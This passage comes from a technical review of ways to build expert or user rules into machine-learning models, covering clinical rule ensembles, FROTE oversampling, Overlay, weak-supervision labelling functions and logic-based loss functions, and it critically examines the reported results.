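| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules deleted | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules deleted | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 10 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The main result is a score of 0.799 for the best of seven versions, against 0.791 for the original model (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.013). Because this version is the best of seven, the difference probably overstates the benefit a little. All seven beat the original model in the second unit, but they share most of their rules, so they aren't seven separate confirmations. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero for only three of them.

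Deleting only the rule about children with 12 hours on the tube accounts for most of the gain. Expert input may not explain all of that gain, because every version with expert input also replaced the lasso coefficients with ridge coefficients. A model with all 46 rules and an ordinary ridge penalty would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such model.

The paper also reports that with expert input, the AUC fell less between the two units, by 0.013 to 0.017 instead of 0.026. This is partly because the models with expert input started from a lower AUC. A hospital that adopts the model cares about its accuracy there rather than the size of the drop. The version with seven rules deleted had one of the smallest drops, but it was less accurate in the second unit than the version with three deleted.

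Digitale and colleagues consider the gain too small to matter for patients. They suggest that the two units were too similar to show a larger gain, since both belong to the same medical centre. The children's diagnoses did differ, however, with injuries and similar causes accounting for 31% of intubations in the second unit and 9% in the training data.

### A study that found no gain

In *Predicting post–liver transplant outcomes in patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure*, Ge, Digitale and colleagues (2023) used the hard version on data from 1,384 transplant patients in California. Fifteen liver specialists rated the rules, and the researchers deleted the most discrepant quarter. The AUC for death within a year was 0.707 with expert input and 0.719 without it. For death within 90 days, it was 0.678 with expert input and 0.707 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

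This provides little evidence about portability, because the test patients were a random fifth of the same database. Ge and colleagues explain that expert input should not help with such a test set.

Their published rankings also raise doubt about whether they deleted the right rules. They list an "empirical risk" of 0.97 for a rule that covers 229 of the 841 training patients, but only 87 training patients died within a year. The figure is therefore probably the share of those 229 who survived, which would mean the model's ranking starts with the safest subgroup. The experts' ranking seems to start with the most dangerous one, since its top rule is a high score on a standard measure of severe liver disease.

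If the two rankings are ordered in opposite directions, a large gap between a rule's two ranks means agreement. The two rules with the largest published gap, 17 places, cover the two subgroups with the lowest survival in the table, and the experts ranked them as the second and third most dangerous. In that case, the procedure would have deleted rules that both the experts and the data supported, and the study would not be a fair test of the method even in its original setting.

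### An early-warning system tested in another country

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) study a much more demanding change of setting in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They developed a warning system on 1,702 intensive-care patients in Guangzhou, China, and tested it on 4,177 patients from the Boston database. The system uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, recorded every second, to predict dangerous episodes within the next three hours.

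A random forest supplied 3,198 rules, the lasso reduced them to 389, and a review with experts left 180. The final system raises an alarm when a patient satisfies any one of them. On test patients in Guangzhou, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and then to 0.56. The results in Boston were:

| System | F1 | Episodes predicted, out of 2,529 | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 rules after expert review | 0.53 | 1,045 | 20 minutes |
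| Random forest, default threshold | 0.46 | 851 | 30 minutes |
| Random forest, threshold tuned for F1 | 0.48 | 1,109 | 40 minutes |

The F1 scores and the shares of episodes predicted imply a precision of about 74% for the rules and 53% for the tuned forest. The rules therefore give far fewer false alarms, but they also make somewhat fewer correct predictions and give half the warning time. Nurses who hear alarms all day might prefer the rules, though the better choice depends on what staff can do with the forest's extra 20 minutes of warning.

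The Boston comparison does not show how much the experts contributed, because it compares the finished system with random forests. The paper's main results include no Boston score for the 389 rules that the program selected by itself. In Guangzhou, the lasso produced half of the improvement before any expert saw a rule.

The other half combines several changes. Three experts scored each rule from 1 to 3, and the researchers excluded rules that had the lowest score and were in the least accurate third. That criterion could remove at most 130 of the 389 rules, but 209 were removed, so other criteria must have removed at least 79. A panel of 15 experts then looked at the cases behind each remaining rule and changed or added conditions. Finally, a program searched for new thresholds. The increase from 0.52 to 0.56 could come from any of these steps.

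The pattern also differs from the one in the earlier studies, where expert input slightly lowered accuracy in the original setting and raised it somewhat elsewhere. The 180 rules outperformed the forest with the default threshold by 0.08 in Guangzhou and 0.07 in Boston. They therefore seem to be a better model in general, rather than one whose advantage comes from portability.

Experts who add conditions can be expected to make a system more cautious, because every added condition narrows a rule. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* reports that an extra condition suggested by medical experts increased one rule's precision and reduced its recall.

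### Rules written for the new setting

Raters can only weaken the rules that a program has found. In *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, Nikitin and Kaski instead let people write new rules after the model has moved to a new setting. Whenever the model gets a case wrong, a person states a rule that would have given the right answer. The rules form a second classifier, which adds up their votes with learned weights, and the final prediction is a mixture:

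$$C(x) = \alpha\, C_{\text{old}}(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, C_{\text{rules}}(x)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the old model decides alone, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the rules count.

The first test used artificial data with four clusters of points at the corners of a square. In the old setting, class A was at the bottom left and class B at the bottom right. In the new setting, A was at the top right and B at the top left, so the old classifier got every new point wrong. With rules from ten people, accuracy was 99.8% in the new setting and remained at 99.5% in the old one. Retraining on correct labels for the new points also reached 99.5% in the new setting, but accuracy in the old one fell to 0.5%.

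The comparison favours the rules because the classifier was linear. Each class occupies two opposite corners of the square, so no straight line can separate the classes. Labels alone could never have produced a linear classifier that works in both settings, though a decision tree might have learned the pattern from the same labels. The results also varied greatly between people. With one person's rules at a time, seven of the ten reached at least 98.5% in the new setting, but the other three reached 50% or less, including one at only 1.5%.

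The more realistic test used a classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative, and moved it from film reviews to reviews of 25 kinds of products, such as groceries and software. Ten people read product reviews along with the correct labels and the model's predictions, and wrote 281 rules. Many rules checked for a word or phrase, such as "funny" or "it's the best".

Nikitin and Kaski report that for most products the mixture was more accurate than the film classifier alone or the film classifier with extra labels. In four of the 25 product groups, it also beat a classifier trained on reviews of that product. These results hold only for some values of $\alpha$, which they did not choose in advance. In the two examples they highlight, the best value was about 0.85, so the film classifier received most of the weight. They note that the best values were similar across products, so a developer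 could perhaps tune $\alpha$ on one product and reuse it on another, but they did not test this.

A word rule can also fail in a new setting. "Funny" is praise in a film review but may well be a complaint in a yoghurt review. The people in this study avoided some of these errors because they were reading reviews from the new setting as they wrote. The clinicians who rated rules had no such help and relied on what they already knew.

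### When experts share the data's bias

Gennatas and colleagues argue that expert knowledge carries over to new settings because it is partly causal. A failing kidney is dangerous in every hospital, whereas the link between a missing oxygen value and survival depends on who orders the test and how a programmer fills it in. On this view, the ratings help because they come from a source other than the records, so they help less if the experts learned from the same practice that produced the records.

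Doctors who rate the rule about pneumonia and asthma from memory may say that asthma lowers the risk, because their own asthmatic patients received prompt treatment and mostly recovered. Their ranking would then match the model's, the gap would be close to zero, and the dangerous rule would keep nearly all its weight. If they think of the disease instead, they will say that asthma raises the risk. The wording of the survey could determine which answer they give.

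Experts can also share a mistake that is absent from the data, such as overestimating the risk of old age. A correct rule then loses influence, and dividing by the SD makes the penalty largest when all the experts make the same mistake.

The extubation study raises a related concern. Digitale and colleagues concede that their model mainly predicts when staff choose to remove the tube, rather than when a child could first have done without it. The clinicians who rated the rules worked in one or both of the two units. Their ratings may have helped in the second unit because the clinicians knew how staff there make this decision, and that knowledge would be of little use in a hospital where staff decide differently.

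In the early-warning study, clinicians helped define the outcome. For more than a fifth of the episodes in each hospital, the records showed no treatment, but experts judged that treatment would have been appropriate. If the experts who revised the rules had the same idea of instability, their rules would agree better with the labels in both countries. We can't tell from the Boston score how much of the agreement comes from that shared idea rather than from knowledge about patients.

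Developers can reduce the problem by recruiting experts from elsewhere. The clinicians in San Francisco had no part in the Boston hospital's coding habits, which may be why its faults stood out in their ratings. But outside experts may be used to different patients. Ge and colleagues, who invited specialists from around the world, point out that the causes of liver failure vary between regions, so a rating that is right for a specialist's own patients could be wrong for those in California.

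## Turning rules into training data

A lender that buys its credit model from a vendor can often only hand over a table of past applications and get a trained model back. It usually can't add constraints to the training or change a rule's weight inside the model. A rule can then influence the training only through the table.

Alkan and colleagues designed FROTE (feedback rule-based oversampling technique), which adds artificial cases that follow the user's rules, retrains the model and checks whether the new model is better. It works with any program that trains a classifier on a labelled table.

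### What FROTE optimises

A model that adopts a new rule but gets worse at everything else is a bad trade, so the objective has a term for each:

$$J = \sum_r \Pr\big(x \in \mathrm{cov}(s_r)\big)\, E\big[L_1(M(x), y_r)\,\big|\,x \in \mathrm{cov}(s_r)\big] + \Pr\big(x \notin \mathrm{cov}(F)\big)\, E\big[L_2(M(x), y)\,\big|\,x \notin \mathrm{cov}(F)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the retrained model, $F$ is the user's rule set, $y_r$ is the label that rule $r$ gives, and $y$ is the recorded label. The sum measures how often the model departs from the rules on cases they cover, and the last term measures its ordinary errors on all other cases. The objective does not use the recorded labels of covered cases, so the rules count as correct by definition.

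Alkan and colleagues report $1 - J$, where higher is better, and use F1 for cases the rules don't cover. Suppose the rules cover 20% of applications, the model follows them on 70% of those, and its F1 elsewhere is 0.90. The score is $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.86$. If the artificial cases raise agreement with the rules to 95% and lower F1 elsewhere to 0.89, the score rises to 0.90.

While running, FROTE weights the two parts equally because nobody knows how many future cases the rules will cover. This can make the model worse overall if a rule covers few cases. Suppose a rule covers 5% of cases, and a batch of artificial cases raises agreement with it by 10 points but lowers performance elsewhere by 5 points. FROTE keeps the batch, although the score weighted by coverage falls by about 4 points.

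### Building an artificial case

The procedure goes like this:

1. Relabel the recorded cases that contradict a rule, or delete them. A user who must not alter the records can skip this step.
2. Pick a batch of base cases from those the rules cover.
3. Create an artificial case near each base case and give it the rule's label.
4. Retrain the model with the batch added. Keep the batch if the objective improves and discard it otherwise.
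5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the artificial cases reach a set limit (in most of the tests, half the size of the original table) or the rounds run out.

Step 3 adapts SMOTE, an older technique for adding examples of a rare class. FROTE finds the five covered cases most similar to the base case, picks one of them at random, and places the new case somewhere on the line between the two. Suppose the lender's new rule is "loan-to-value ratio at least 90% implies reject", and the random position is a quarter of the way along:

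| | Loan-to-value | Income | Age | Employment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 92% | €50,000 | 40 | Salaried | Approve |
| Chosen neighbour | 96% | €62,000 | 36 | Self-employed | Approve |
| Artificial case | 93% | €53,000 | 39 | Salaried | Reject |

The income, for example, is $50{,}000 + 0.25 \times 12{,}000 = 53{,}000$. Employment is a category, so FROTE uses the most common value among the five neighbours, which here is "salaried". FROTE takes the label from the rule, whereas ordinary SMOTE would have copied "approve" from the base case.

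FROTE needs at least six cases that the rule covers, a base case and five neighbours. If there are fewer, it temporarily relaxes the rule. Suppose the rule is "loan-to-value ratio at least 90% and age under 25 implies reject", and only two records satisfy its conditions. The rule would cover 40 records without the age condition and 15 without the loan-to-value condition, so FROTE drops the age condition to keep more cases. The artificial case must still satisfy the full rule, so FROTE sets its age below 25. A rule can therefore take effect even if no existing record fits it, but the artificial case may combine an age of 24 with the income of a 40-year-old.

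Alkan and colleagues also tried choosing base cases with an integer program that favours cases near the model's decision boundary. This usually needed fewer artificial cases than random selection, but neither method clearly scored better. They suspect random selection has an advantage because it can't overfit the objective, which FROTE computes on the training data. Retraining takes the most computation, with up to 200 rounds in the tests. That is manageable for a model trained on a small table but rarely for a large neural network.

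### When two rules conflict

The training objective needs a single verdict for each case the rules cover. Suppose one loan officer's rule rejects any application with a loan-to-value ratio of at least 90%, and another's approves any applicant with a state guarantee. Some applications meet both conditions, so the rules give them conflicting verdicts.

The developer can remove the overlap from both rules. They become "ratio at least 90% and no guarantee implies reject" and "guarantee and ratio below 90% implies approve". Neither rule then covers guaranteed applications with a ratio of at least 90%, so the objective uses the recorded labels for them, and training follows past decisions. This makes sense if the lender's policy hasn't changed, but not if the officers disagree about a new one.

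The developer can also write a separate rule for the overlap that mixes the two labels, either evenly or weighted towards the more trusted officer's label. FROTE then draws the labels of the artificial cases at random in those proportions. An even mixture reflects the disagreement, but a model that has to approve or reject must still output one of the two labels.

Asking the officers to agree takes longer, but it may reveal a reason neither wrote down, such as the guarantee covering only part of the loan. Conflicts also become harder to avoid as rule sets grow. For some datasets, Alkan and colleagues could not find conflict-free sets of 15 or 20 of their artificial rules.

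### How well the model follows the rules

Alkan and colleagues ran their tests on eight public datasets of 569 to 45,222 cases, using three learners: logistic regression (a linear classifier), a random forest, and LightGBM, which builds trees by gradient boosting. They used Dash and colleagues' column generation method to describe an initial model as rules. They then simulated a user's edits, without human participants, by reversing a comparison, changing a value and adding a condition from another rule. Each edited rule covered 5% to 25% of the cases.

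FROTE generally improved on relabelling alone. It helped most when the training data contained no covered cases, since relabelling then has nothing to change. The gains also tended to be larger for logistic regression. On wine-quality data, logistic regression's agreement with the rules rose by 35 percentage points on average, while its F1 elsewhere fell by 0.023. The gains required adding artificial cases equal to between 1% and 36% of the original table for logistic regression, depending on the dataset, but about 1% or less for random forests. One would expect this difference, because a forest, unlike a linear classifier, can change its answer in one region without affecting the others.

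These scores count a prediction for a covered case as correct if it matches the edited rule, even though the edits were random. The tests therefore show that FROTE can make a model follow a rule with little loss of performance on other cases, but they don't show that the model becomes more accurate when a real expert writes the rule.

In a smaller experiment on overconfident experts, the test cases kept their original labels, and FROTE gave artificial cases the rule's label only with probability $p$. On the mushroom data, accuracy on covered cases rose by 25 points with $p = 0.8$ and by 17 points with $p = 1$. On the wine data, it rose by 45 points with $p = 0.6$ and by 34 points with $p = 1$, although the overall score fell slightly at every value of $p$. So trusting a rule less than fully can improve accuracy on the cases it covers more than following it completely. But these rules can't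 have been very wrong if following them completely still improved accuracy. The model had no training cases in the region the rules covered, so even a mediocre rule could help.

### Overlay: editing the model's answers

Daly, Mattetti, Alkan and Nair had earlier tried applying edited rules without retraining. Their method, Overlay, is the override described in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*. It has a soft and a hard version.

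Suppose the model's explanation for an approval is "age over 26, income over 50,000 and a master's degree", and the user raises the age limit to 30. A 28-year-old with the required income and degree satisfies the old rule but not the new one. The soft version changes the applicant's age to 25, just below the old limit, and runs the model again. If the model rejects the changed application, Overlay rejects the applicant. If the model still approves it, perhaps because of excellent savings, Overlay keeps the approval. The hard version rejects the applicant without a second run, as the edited rule requires.

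Alkan and colleagues compared both versions with FROTE, using three rules at a time and averaging 50 runs. On the breast-cancer data, the score changed as follows:

| Learner | FROTE | Soft Overlay | Hard Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.030 | −0.008 | −0.237 |
| Random forest | +0.041 | +0.001 | −0.215 |
| LightGBM | +0.033 | +0.006 | −0.207 |

Most of the damage from hard Overlay occurred outside the rules' coverage, where F1 fell by about 0.3. Overlay can affect these cases because it treats an edited rule as a replacement for the old one, so it also flips the label of cases that satisfy only the old rule, like the 28-year-old. Random edits may create many such cases, so the comparison probably makes hard Overlay look worse than it would with a modest edit, such as moving an age limit by a few years.

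FROTE didn't perform best in every case either, although the paper's text reports that it did. On census data about income, soft Overlay improved the random forest by 0.114, while FROTE improved it by only 0.036. FROTE did better with the other two learners.

Daly and colleagues reported better results for Overlay on four datasets. The soft version improved a logistic regression model between retrainings and did better than the hard version except on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the answer. In another test, the underlying model had been trained on only 2% of the data. Soft Overlay soon fell behind a model retrained on newly labelled cases, because changing the input helps little if the underlying model also classifies the changed case badly. Hard Overlay beat both. However, the simulated user's rules came from a program trained on the whole dataset, including the test cases, which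 gave Overlay an advantage it would not have with a real user.

Overlay is still the better choice when a policy takes effect tomorrow or when nobody can retrain the model. Unlike FROTE, a hard override also guarantees compliance in every case a rule covers. Daly and colleagues see Overlay as a temporary measure and suggest moving the rule into training once the training process can incorporate it. They add that it may be time to retrain when the soft and hard versions start to diverge.

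### Rules that vote on missing labels

FROTE needs a labelled table, but many organisations have thousands of cases and hardly any labels. In that case, a person can write labelling functions, which are rules that give a case a provisional label or abstain. One function might label a message as spam if it contains a web link, and another might label it as genuine if it mentions a known contact. These functions make mistakes and sometimes contradict each other. Researchers call training on such labels weak supervision, and Snorkel is the best-known system for it.

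The simplest way to combine the functions is a majority vote. A label model instead estimates how accurate each function is and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It can do this without any true labels, using how often the functions agree.

Suppose three functions vote +1 for "spam" or −1 for "genuine" on every message. Let $a_i$ be the share of messages function $i$ gets right minus the share it gets wrong, and let $m_{ij}$ be the share on which functions $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the functions make their mistakes independently, then $m_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and therefore

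$$a_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

Everything on the right-hand side can be calculated without knowing any true labels. If functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives $a_1^2 = 0.64$ and $a_1 = 0.8$, so function 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3. The negative root fits the equations equally well, so the method has to assume that the functions are better than guessing.

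The assumption of independence is more of a problem. Suppose functions 1 and 2 are copies of each other, each right 70% of the time, and function 3 is independent and right 80% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the formula gives them an estimated accuracy of 100%, and gives function 3, which is actually the most accurate, only 62%.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) applies a label model to hospital discharge notes. It uses 15 labeling functions based on diagnosis codes, 8 based on text patterns and 96 based on a language model's output. The 96 come from three variants of the extraction for each of 32 items. If all three variants misread the same sentence, their agreement could make the mistake look reliable.

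The label model turns the votes into probabilities. With the accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from above, suppose function 1 votes "spam" and the other two vote "genuine". If both labels are equally common, the chance that the message is genuine is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 51\%$$

A majority vote would label this message genuine. A classifier trained on the probabilities is barely shifted toward either label by this message and learns more from clearer ones. Because the classifier uses all the words in a message, it can also label messages on which every function abstained. *RuleChef* (2026) instead keeps the rules as the final model, which is easier to explain.

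### When labelling functions are worth writing

Zhu and colleagues had argued that weak supervision is often a waste of effort, because training on 50 correct labels worked as well or better on many standard datasets. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that those datasets were too easy. They measured how many correct labels a classifier needs before labelling functions stop adding anything. The number was under 200 on four of six older datasets, but over 1,000 on a task with 77 kinds of banking query. On a task about unfair contract terms, training on all 200 available labels gave an F1 of 0.35, and adding functions written by a law student raised it to 0.58.

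Zhang and colleagues revised existing functions for a task about how chemicals affect proteins, with advice from a neuroscience student. Precision rose from 55% to 63%, and coverage fell from 86% to 81%. Measured by F1, the revised functions were worth about 1,600 correct labels, up from about 800.

Estimating the functions' accuracies made little difference, however. Majority vote was among the best methods tested, and on the contract task it did much better than FlyingSquid, a label model that works with groups of three functions, as in the example above.

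Functions can also work in a new setting. Zhang and colleagues took functions written for English voice commands and used them to label Chinese and Japanese commands translated into English. In each language, a classifier trained on correct labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match the one trained on the functions' labels. But the commands in the dataset had the same content in every language, and real users in Japan may ask for different things.

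### Asking about rules as well as cases

Because people find it hard to think of good labelling functions from scratch, INTERVAL, the system from *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, proposes them. It picks a case on which the current classifier has low confidence and has the expert label it. It then searches for rules that give this case the same label, cover at least 100 unlabelled cases, and are right on at least 75% of the labelled cases they cover. The expert accepts or rejects the best one.

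Rules can use features other than the words in the text. For a restaurant review, INTERVAL prompts a language model to complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is …" and uses the answer as a feature. A rule such as "if the answer is 'terrible', the review is negative" can cover complaints that share no words.

Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano tested this on six text datasets, starting with 20 labelled cases per class and allowing 100 questions:

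| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting labels only | 68.0 |
| 100 more labelled cases, chosen by active learning | 76.1 |
| Existing expert-written rules, no questions | 76.8 |
| INTERVAL: 50 cases and 50 rules | 82.8 |
| All training labels | 88.0 |

(Active learning means that the program chooses which cases to ask about.) With only 10 questions, INTERVAL already reached 76.2.

This assumes that judging a rule takes no longer than labelling a case. The researchers tested how much longer a rule could take before INTERVAL lost its advantage. On average, INTERVAL was still worthwhile when judging a rule took up to 5.2 times as long as labelling a case, ranging from 2 times for classifying questions to 9 times for Yelp reviews. At 9 times, labelling 10 reviews and judging 10 rules takes as long as labelling 100 reviews, and was still as useful.

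The experts were simulated, which makes these figures optimistic. The program simulating them used the true labels of all the cases a rule covered, and accepted the rule if it was right often enough. A person sees only a few examples and has to guess whether the rule holds for the rest. When INTERVAL proposed that news articles containing "international" belong under "World", the simulated expert rejected the rule because the word also appears in business news, but a real editor in a hurry might have accepted it.

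Karamanolakis and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 combinations of rules, label models and classifiers per dataset. On all six datasets, the precision of the combined rules predicted the classifier's F1 better than their coverage did. The team suggests focusing on precision once the rules cover half the cases. This fits the result on chemicals and proteins, where more precise functions helped even though they covered less.

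### Rules written by language models

Language models can now draft labelling functions in seconds. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) reports promising results for these functions compared with human-designed ones. But like human-written functions, the drafts can be wrong, so someone still has to correct them. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) automates some of this work.

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users correct the rules themselves. It groups phrases by meaning, so a user can combine "not" with "agree with" into a rule for opposition without writing code. The tool shows the user texts that the rules give conflicting labels or no label, and texts that a trained classifier labels with low confidence. A language model then suggests labels, phrases and new rules for the user to accept or change.

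Nine people used the tool, nine wrote functions in Snorkel, and nine labelled texts by hand. On 370 restaurant reviews, the tool's users reached about the same accuracy as those who labelled by hand and clearly higher accuracy than the Snorkel group. On 10,000 tweets, the tool's users reached 85% accuracy significantly faster. Another nine people reused the functions they had written for the reviews, which helped them reach high accuracy on the tweets quickly.

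In a separate test with 18 people, adding the language model's suggestions to the tool improved accuracy and saved time. Participants could also correct single labels, so not all of the improvement came from better rules. The participants in both tests had computer science backgrounds and judged the sentiment of reviews and tweets or the topic of news articles, which most people can do. Doctors or lawyers working on specialist texts might find the suggestions less useful.

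Correcting a language model's rules can take little effort and still bring little benefit. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) asked specialists to correct rules that a language model had written about configuring software. Each specialist needed only 6 to 10 short email exchanges. With the corrected rules, a program for finding good settings achieved the best statistical rank on 7 of 8 tasks. A simple search method that used no language model and no experts did too, so there is little sign that the rules were needed.

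Language models can also label cases directly, but their accuracy depends on the task. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compares one model's labels for social media posts with those of two human annotators. In a task about suicidal thoughts, the model and the annotators agreed on 88.8% of posts, although the model missed 29 of the 65 posts that the annotators had marked. On the other task they agreed on only 55.6%, and only 28% of the posts the model flagged were correct. Finding these errors required the human labels, but the annotators had no clinical training. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a method that needs less human labeling, in which a second language model reviews the provisional labels and people label only the test data. The test data can be used to measure how good the final classifier is,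 but no person corrects the labels it learns from.

A rule that works where it was written can fail elsewhere. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system took corrections to 299 answers about clinical trials, simulated from reference answers, and turned them into reusable rules. On 1,201 new questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. But the system applied one rule to 17 questions about a related group of drugs, and F1 for those questions fell from 100% to 5.9%. The system's rules need expert approval, and the expert has to consider where else a rule will apply as well as whether it is right.

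## Rules in the loss function of a neural network

Developers who control a network's training can add the rule to the loss, so that the network learns from the data and the rule in a single run, without FROTE's repeated retraining. The loss must fall smoothly as the network's predictions come closer to obeying the rule.

### Two ways to obey

Take the rule that any picture labelled "shark" must also be labelled "fish", or "if A then B" for short. Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of $a = 0.8$ for "shark" and $b = 0.3$ for "fish". The labels break the rule only if A is true and B is false. If we treat the two labels as independent, the chance of this is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so the rule holds with probability 0.44. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

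$$-\ln\big(1 - a(1-b)\big) = -\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$$

Training can lower this loss to 0.65 by raising $b$ from 0.3 to 0.4, or to 0.67 by lowering $a$ from 0.8 to 0.7. Reducing the network's confidence that the picture shows a shark therefore lowers the loss almost as much as increasing its confidence that the picture shows a fish.

In practice, training does both at once. If it could adjust the two probabilities directly, in very small steps and without any data, $b$ would rise to 1 while $a$ fell to about 0.39. The network would then obey the rule but no longer call the picture a shark. If $b$ had started at 0.1, $a$ would have reached 0 first, with $b$ at only 0.59. (The quantity $a^2 - (1-b)^2$ stays constant along the way, which gives both end points.)

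The mortgage rule doesn't have this problem because its condition concerns a recorded feature. If the loan-to-value ratio is 92%, then $a = 1$ whatever the network predicts. The loss becomes $-\ln b$, which is the standard loss for an example labelled "reject".

The problem arises when the network must also predict the rule's condition. For example, a lender might require a manual review for self-employed applicants and use a network to predict both employment and the need for a review from application letters. If the network satisfies the rule by lowering the predicted probability that applicants are self-employed, self-employed applicants will miss the review.

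### Semantic loss and fuzzy logic

The loss above is an example of semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* introduced. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule. Three combinations satisfy "if A then B": both true (0.24), both false (0.14) and only B true (0.06). Their probabilities again add up to 0.44. Equivalent forms of a rule are satisfied by the same combinations, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form never changes its loss.

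Semantic loss can also help a network learn from unlabelled images. The rule "exactly one of the ten digits is correct" gives a high loss when the network spreads its probability over several digits, which pushes the network towards a definite answer. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, this rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for all the images, it made no real difference, because a network that fits the labels already satisfies the rule.

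In a harder test, a network had to find the shortest path across a small grid with some connections missing. The rule required the chosen connections to form a path from the start to the destination. Semantic loss increased the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of fully correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. The share of individual connections the network got right fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. Semantic loss is a soft constraint, since 30% of the answers still broke the rule.

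The number of combinations doubles with each additional output, so the rule is converted into a circuit before training. This makes the loss quick to compute if the circuit is small, but for some rules the conversion itself is very hard.

Fuzzy logic, the smooth arithmetic mentioned in the first section, avoids the list of combinations. It has several formulas for "if–then", and van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compared how well networks learn with them. They labelled only 1% of a set of handwritten digits and added rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". The middle columns below apply each formula to the shark example:

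| Formula for "if A then B" | Truth | Pull to raise $b$ | Pull to lower $a$ | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz: $\min(1,\ 1-a+b)$ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 97.0% |
| Product: $1-a+ab$ | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 96.9% |
| Kleene–Dienes: $\max(1-a,\ b)$ | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 96.1% |
| No rules | – | – | – | 95.0% |
| Goguen: $b/a$ if $a > b$, otherwise 1 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 94.0% |
| Gödel: $b$ if $a > b$, otherwise 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 90.6% |

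The product formula matches semantic loss here, but not for every rule. "If A then A" is always true, yet with $a = 0.8$ the product formula gives $1 - 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.84$. Training would then change the network to satisfy a rule that every possible output already satisfies.

The Gödel formula never lowers $a$, but it did worse than using no rules. With the product formula, 92% of the total pull went towards denying conditions, and 99% of that pull was in the right direction. Van Krieken and colleagues explain this with the rule "all ravens are black". If a network labels an object as a raven that isn't black, the raven label is more likely to be wrong than the colour, because most objects that aren't black aren't ravens.

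### When denying the condition does harm

Denial becomes a problem when the rule is the network's only source of information about a class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes and added the rule "if the image turned upside down is a nine, the image is a six".

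Networks trained with five earlier methods, including semantic loss, did not recognise a single six. With semantic loss, 97% of the sixes in the test data still satisfied the rule, always because the network didn't classify the upside-down image as a nine. A developer who measured only compliance would have thought the rule had worked. It is safer to measure separately how often the network predicts the rule's condition and how often it predicts the conclusion.

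Li and colleagues give each way of satisfying a rule its own weight, which training adjusts. Their network recognised 97.7% of the sixes, but the method recognised none in a similar test by Takemura and Inoue (2026), reported in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They trained for only five passes over 10,000 examples, so the method might have needed longer, but it is hard to rely on when its results depend so much on the set-up.

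Only two of the seven methods with rules recognised most of the sixes in the new test. DeepStochLog, an older system, recognised 97.7% and Takemura and Inoue's own method 92.3%, but on a second collection of digits these figures fell to 56.6% and 42.4%. With semantic loss, the rule lowered overall accuracy to 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network without rules. The network trained with semantic loss may also have stopped recognising ordinary nines, which look like upside-down sixes.

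A network can also satisfy rules by giving its labels the wrong meaning. In another of Takemura and Inoue's tests, a network saw pairs of digits and learned only from their sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums still hold if the network reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3.

In principle, adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 excludes every wrong reading. With it, the accuracy of NeurASP, an older system, rose from 41% to 97%. Takemura and Inoue's method reached only 68%, and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Semantic loss never got above 27%. More rules can therefore remove an ambiguity, but only if the training method can use them.

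### Layers that guarantee a rule

Developers can also build a rule into the network's final layer. Most classifiers already do this for the rule "exactly one label", using a layer called softmax that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the shark rule, a final layer could replace the probability of "fish" with the larger of the probabilities of "shark" and "fish", here 0.8. If the network assigns every label whose probability is above 0.5, it can never output "shark" without "fish", even for new pictures, though it can still be wrong about both labels.

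Such layers exist only for some kinds of rules, and a guarantee can reduce accuracy. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compares a network that has equations built in with networks that have penalties, on a model of a distillation process:

| Network | Average violation | Squared error on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.239 | 0.00000004 |
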